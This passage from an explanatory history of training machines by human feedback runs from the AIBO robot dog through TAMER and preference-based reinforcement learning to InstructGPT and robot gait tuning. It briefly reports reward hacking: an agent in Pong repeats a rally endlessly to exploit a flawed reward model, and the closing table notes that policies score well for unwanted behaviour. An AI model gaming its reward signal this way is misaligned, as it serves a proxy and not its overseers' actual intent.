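In a typical run, the robot first moved at random and mostly ignored the toys. It then concentrated on one kind of action at a time. It tried biting in every direction, looked around, barked in every direction, went back to biting and then swung its leg at whatever was there. It matched actions to objects only later, biting a toy elephant's ear and hitting a toy that hung above the mat. Eventually, it turned to the other robot and made sounds, which the other robot imitated. The same rule that led it to the toys also led it to the other robot, without Kaplan and Oudeyer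 having programmed any special interest in that robot.

*How This Dog Teaches Itself New Tricks* (Port, 2005), written for BusinessWeek, described a version of the experiment in which an AIBO moved its legs and head aimlessly for a few hours, learned to crawl and walk, and then began to push toy balls and follow them. In the interview with Asaro, Kaplan remembered a robot that learned to walk backward and did so for an hour. It spent another hour learning to turn left and right, and learned to go forward only in the third hour.

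The researchers did not program the order in which these skills appeared, but they strongly influenced the result by choosing the toys and deciding when the second robot would answer. They acknowledged that their system could not yet organize simple skills into more complex ones, as children do.

A robot driven by curiosity didn't need a constant teacher, but its owner had no way to ask it for anything. An AIBO might spend an hour walking backward when its owner wanted it to dig. Kaplan originally hoped that learning from curiosity and learning from a person would work together, and that once a robot had become interested in an object on its own, a person could easily teach it the object's name.

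Sony discontinued the AIBO in 2006, after seven years on the market. Kaplan left for the Swiss university EPFL, and told Asaro that working for a company that no longer made robots was much less interesting. He considered the AIBO a success in some ways but thought its price had been a problem, because the robot looked like a toy and cost as much as a computer.

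## From TAMER to RLHF, 2008 to 2026

In 2008, two years after Sony discontinued the AIBO, Bradley Knox and Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin published *TAMER*, a more general way for people to train machines with rewards. They gave "clicker training" as another name for this kind of teaching and cited the AIBO article as an example. In a 2009 paper, they used the term more narrowly, for training in which people can give only positive feedback. This narrower sense fits the AIBO, whose trainers had no way to signal "no".

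TAMER stands for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. Its trainers can disapprove as well as approve, which they did in the experiments by pressing one of two keys. The larger change is that a TAMER agent learns to predict the trainer's feedback, whereas the AIBO used "good" to decide where to search next. The agent can therefore estimate how good an action is even if nobody has rated it, and it can keep working after the trainer leaves.

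### Predicting the trainer's feedback

Knox and Stone describe the trainer's feedback as a function, H(s, a), which is the number a person would give the agent for taking action a in state s. The agent can't see this function, so it learns an estimate of it, written Ĥ. In the experiments, Ĥ was a weighted sum of features, which are numbers that describe the situation and the effects of an action. Whenever the trainer gives feedback h, the agent compares it with its prediction and corrects each weight:

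error = h − Ĥ(s, a)

new weight = old weight + α × error × feature

The step size, α, controls how large each correction is. The method is supervised learning, in which a program learns from labeled examples, and the trainer's feedback is the label.

Knox and Stone used the computer game Tetris as one of their test tasks. In Tetris, four-block pieces fall onto a grid, and the player clears a row by filling it. Knox and Stone described the board with 22 features, including the height of each column and the number of holes (empty cells with a block somewhere above them).

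Suppose, using invented numbers, that there were only two features: how many holes a move adds and how much it raises the tallest column. Both weights start at zero. The agent places a piece that adds two holes and raises the tallest column by one row, and the trainer rates the move −1. If α is 0.1, the weight for holes becomes 0.1 × (−1) × 2 = −0.2, and the weight for height becomes −0.1. The next piece could either add one hole, for a predicted feedback of −0.2, or raise the tallest column by one row, for −0.1. The agent chooses the second, although the trainer has never rated either move.

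The agent always takes the action with the highest predicted feedback. It still tries new actions, because each time the trainer disapproves of one, the predicted feedback for that action falls, until another action has a higher prediction. Knox and Stone acknowledge that this may not be enough when the trainer doesn't know about a good action.

Unlike Sophie, the simulated baker at MIT, a TAMER agent doesn't add up future rewards, because Knox and Stone assume that the trainer has already taken long-term effects into account. A person who sees a Tetris piece cover a gap can disapprove immediately because of the trouble it will cause several pieces later. The agent only needs to predict that reaction, but it can't correct a trainer who misjudges a move's long-term effects.

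### When feedback arrives late

A Tetris agent placed less than one piece per second, so trainers had time to react to each move. In the other test, Mountain Car, a simulated car has to rock back and forth between two hills until it has enough momentum to reach the top of one. The car acted about every 150 milliseconds, and people need at least 200 milliseconds to respond, so the car had already taken another action by the time a trainer pressed a key.

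Knox and Stone dealt with this by dividing the credit among recent actions according to the probability that the trainer was responding to each one. For Mountain Car, they assumed that feedback arrives between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds after the action that prompted it, with every delay in that range equally likely. If the trainer presses a key just as an action ends, that action gets no credit, because it began only 0.15 seconds ago. The one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each. The agent then combines the features of these actions in the same proportions and updates its weights as usual.

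### Tetris and Mountain Car

Knox and Stone measured how well the training worked, which nobody had done for the AIBO. Nine people, four of whom had no background in computer science, trained Tetris agents. By the third game, the agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines.

| Method | Lines at game 3 | Lines at peak | Games to reach peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
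| Policy iteration | About 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Cross-entropy method | About 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |
| Genetic algorithm | About 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |

TAMER learned much faster than the other methods, but its final performance was far below the best. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they thought the agent couldn't get any better. Knox and Stone suspected that the way they updated the weights had limited how well it could play. They also mentioned a version of the relational method that cleared about 42 lines by its third game, but its developers rejected that version because it soon got worse.

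Nineteen people trained Mountain Car agents with TAMER. Knox and Stone compared these agents with two versions of Sarsa, a standard reinforcement learning method, one tuned to do well over 3 attempts and the other over 20. On average, the TAMER agents consistently beat the first version. They beat the second for the first five attempts, then did about as well as it. The five best trainers produced agents that beat both versions throughout, while the five worst produced agents somewhat worse than the version tuned for 20 attempts. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

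These are good results for a few minutes of key presses, but they depended on researchers choosing suitable features. They also left open what happens when a trainer's standards change. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) later studied feedback that depends on the learner's current behavior. For example, a trainer may praise an action in a beginner but ignore it in an expert.

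When dog trainers shape a behavior, they raise their standards by withholding the click for movements that used to earn it. This would not work with TAMER, because the agent does not learn from silence, which may only mean that the trainer has stopped paying attention. If a rough attempt had once earned praise, the agent would keep predicting praise for it until the trainer expressed disapproval.

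### What a trainer's silence means

In 2014, Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues argued in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* that a program can learn from a trainer's silence if it knows the trainer's habits. They asked university students and amateur dog trainers to teach an animated dog to chase rats out of a cornfield. A rat appeared every two seconds at one of 12 places around the field, and the dog had to run toward it.

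Many people rewarded correct moves and did nothing about wrong ones. The journal version, *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015), reports 125 such training sessions and 93 in which the trainer usually responded to both correct and wrong moves. The trainer mainly punished mistakes and left correct moves alone in only six sessions, and rarely responded at all in three. The article gives clicker training as an example of the most common strategy, since a dog can take the absence of a click as a sign that it did something wrong.

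The researchers' program uses probabilities to reach the same conclusion. Suppose a trainer stays silent 10% of the time when a move looks right and 90% of the time when it looks wrong, and misjudges one move in five. The probability of silence is then 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26 after a correct move and 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.74 after a wrong one. If the dog can go in four directions and has no information about which is right, each starts with a 25% chance of being correct. After one silence, the chance that the direction it tried is correct drops to about 10%. With a trainer who only punishes, silence would raise that chance.

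In the first user study, the program learned the whole task in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% for a method similar to TAMER and 19% for one similar to Cobot, the chat agent. Its advantage came from treating each response as evidence about the right action rather than as a quantity of reward. The result does not show that silence helped, because the program assumed that its trainers usually responded to everything and so learned almost nothing from their silences.

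The second study is better evidence. Loftin and colleagues added a version that inferred each trainer's habits during the lesson. It learned the whole task in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for the original. Many of these trainers had experience with dogs, and people with that experience were more likely to reward correct moves and ignore mistakes.

The AIBO's rule of trying something else after a silence therefore suited the most common kind of trainer. But the rule was fixed, so it would have failed with anyone who gave feedback only when the robot made a mistake.

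### Comparing clips instead of rating actions

TAMER and the cornfield program needed someone to watch while they learned. This becomes impractical for deep reinforcement learning, which trains large neural networks and can require thousands of hours of experience. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) reduced the work by having people judge only a small sample of the agent's behavior. Its method is an early form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

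The agent acts in a simulated world, and the program picks pairs of clips of its behavior, each one to two seconds long. A person says which clip is better, or answers that they are equally good or that it is impossible to tell. The reward model, which the AIBO lacked, is a neural network that learns to predict these judgments. At the same time, a standard reinforcement learning program trains the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to earn the most predicted reward. As the agent improves, people judge new clips, and the reward model learns from those judgments too.

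The reward model gives a number to each moment of a clip. If R₁ and R₂ are the totals for two clips, the predicted probability that a person will prefer the first is:

P(first preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Only the difference between the totals matters. If they are equal, the probability is 50%. A lead of 1 raises it to 73%, and a lead of 2 to 88%. Chess ratings similarly use the gap between two players' ratings to predict who will win. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made more probable. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so the predicted probability of a choice never exceeds 95%.

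Unlike TAMER, this method plans ahead. The policy can accept a low predicted reward now to get higher ones later, so nobody has to judge the long-term effects of each action.

On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched agents that received the true reward. Results were mixed on seven Atari games, which took 5,500 comparisons each. In the racing game Enduro, human feedback worked better than the game's own score because people rewarded any progress toward passing other cars. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. A typical comparison took three to five seconds, so the experiments with human feedback needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. People judged less than 1% of what the agents did.

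The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, using 900 comparisons made in under an hour. They made these comparisons themselves, so the example is weak evidence of how well a beginner would do. But nobody had programmed the backflip in advance, whereas Sony had programmed the AIBO's tricks.

A reward model can also be wrong in ways that a policy learns to exploit. In one test, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training. In the table-tennis game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it repeated the same rally endlessly. The reward model had learned only part of the goal from the early clips. People therefore need to keep judging new behavior as the agent changes.

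### From simulated robots to chatbots

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied RLHF to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, and called the result InstructGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote examples of good answers, which the model learned to imitate. They then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to the same prompt, an efficient way to collect comparisons because ranking nine answers gives 36. A reward model was trained on rankings for about 33,000 prompts. It then scored the language model's answers while that model was trained on about 31,000 prompts.

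Ouyang and colleagues penalized the language model for moving too far from the version trained by imitation, to limit how much it could exploit errors in the reward model. They also tested whether reward models had learned more than the preferences of the contractors who ranked their training data. The models correctly predicted those contractors' choices 72.4% of the time and other contractors' choices 69.6% of the time.

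Contractors preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues describe this as training on the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and not on human values in general.

Developers of language models now combine human judgments with other signals. AI models can rate answers more cheaply than people can, and for some tasks a program can check the answer, for example by running code to see whether it works. Human comparisons remain useful where people disagree about what is best or where a program can't check the answer.

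Some researchers are also trying to do without the reward model. In *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the policy predicts which behavior people will prefer, based on how likely it is to produce each one. *SP3O* (2026) uses comparisons of short segments to estimate how much better one was than the other, and updates the policy directly. Removing the reward model prevents the policy from exploiting it, but the policy can still pick up mistakes in people's judgments.

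### Back to four-legged robots

Robots remain harder to train than chatbots because each attempt takes time and an owner will tolerate only a limited number. Bıyık, summarizing a talk at a 2025 AI conference, describes methods that let non-experts adapt a robot through comparisons, ratings, ordinary language or their own demonstrations. *Towards Better Robot Learners* (Candon, 2025) adds non-verbal behavior, which a robot could use when people give no deliberate feedback.

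Clark, Hejna and Sadigh (2025), in *Efficiently Generating Expressive Quadruped Behaviors via Language-Guided Preference Learning*, tested a combination of language and rankings on Pupper, a small four-legged robot. They first used simulation to train a single policy that could make the robot walk in many ways, depending on five numbers. One set the speed, another set the tilt of the body, and the other three determined whether the robot trotted, paced or bounded.

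A user then asks for something like a "happy" walk. GPT-4 suggests several sets of numbers, the robot walks with each set, and the user ranks the walks. The program searches for the five numbers that best explain the ranking, using the same kind of formula as Christiano and colleagues. To get more data from each ranking, it assumes that a user who prefers one walk to another would also prefer any short piece of the first to a short piece of the second. The robot can use the new numbers without further training.

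In simulation, an expert defined target settings for five moods, and a program ranked the candidates by how well they matched. The average error was 0.223, compared with 0.455 when the candidates were random and 0.821 when GPT-4 chose the settings without rankings. Eleven people then watched videos of the results and preferred the combined method about 76% of the time. They rated it 5.46 out of 7 for matching the intended mood, compared with 3.90 for a version in which GPT-4 ranked its own suggestions. AI feedback was therefore a poor substitute in this case, although GPT-4 is now an old model.

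In a final test, five people each described two behaviors and ranked four candidates for each. They again preferred the combined method about 77% of the time, and it scored 5.5 out of 7. When they instead kept describing the changes they wanted, the result scored 4.2. With only five participants, these figures are rough, but they suggest that people find it easier to recognize the right walk than to describe it.

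Pupper's users could adjust how the robot moved, which AIBO trainers could not. But the AIBO method was designed to teach sequences of behaviors, which Clark and colleagues list as a problem for future work. They also expect their method to need more rankings as the number of settings grows.

Dog-training methods have also returned to robotics. In *Teaching Robots Like Dogs*, Yoon, Kang and colleagues (2026) teach robots agile navigation through gestures, speech and luring. Kaplan and Oudeyer had passed over luring in favor of shaping.

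### Who cited whom

Citations loosely connect the AIBO to modern chatbots. Both TAMER papers cite the 2002 AIBO article. Christiano and colleagues cite TAMER but not the AIBO work. They acknowledge that TAMER also learns a reward function, but say it dealt with much simpler settings. They credit papers by Riad Akrour and colleagues for their basic approach, and a 2012 paper by Aaron Wilson and colleagues for their way of asking for comparisons.

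Ouyang and colleagues cite the 2017 paper as a source of their technique, but they don't cite TAMER or the AIBO article. The Kaplan in their references and acknowledgments is Jared Kaplan, an AI researcher, not Frédéric. Even Clark and colleagues, who worked with a four-legged robot, don't cite the AIBO article, though they do cite TAMER and the 2017 paper.

### The three methods compared

| | AIBO method | TAMER | RLHF |
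|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | "Good" for progress, "Bravo" or a pat for success | Positive or negative feedback on recent actions | Comparisons or rankings of clips or answers |
| Timing | During the lesson, right after each behavior | While the agent acts, with an allowance for slow reactions | Afterward, on a sample of what the agent did |
| What the machine learns | Which behaviors go with a command and, if the graph can change, which transitions the owner likes | A prediction of the trainer's feedback | A reward model, and a policy trained to score well on it |
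| New situations | Needs a person to judge each step | Can judge new actions if the features describe them well | Can judge new behavior, but less reliably when it differs from the examples people compared |
| How the signal can mislead | The trainer and the behavior graph disagree about which behaviors are close, so "good" leads the wrong way | The trainer's standards rise, but the agent still expects praise for what used to be good enough | The policy exploits errors in the reward model and scores well for behavior people don't want |
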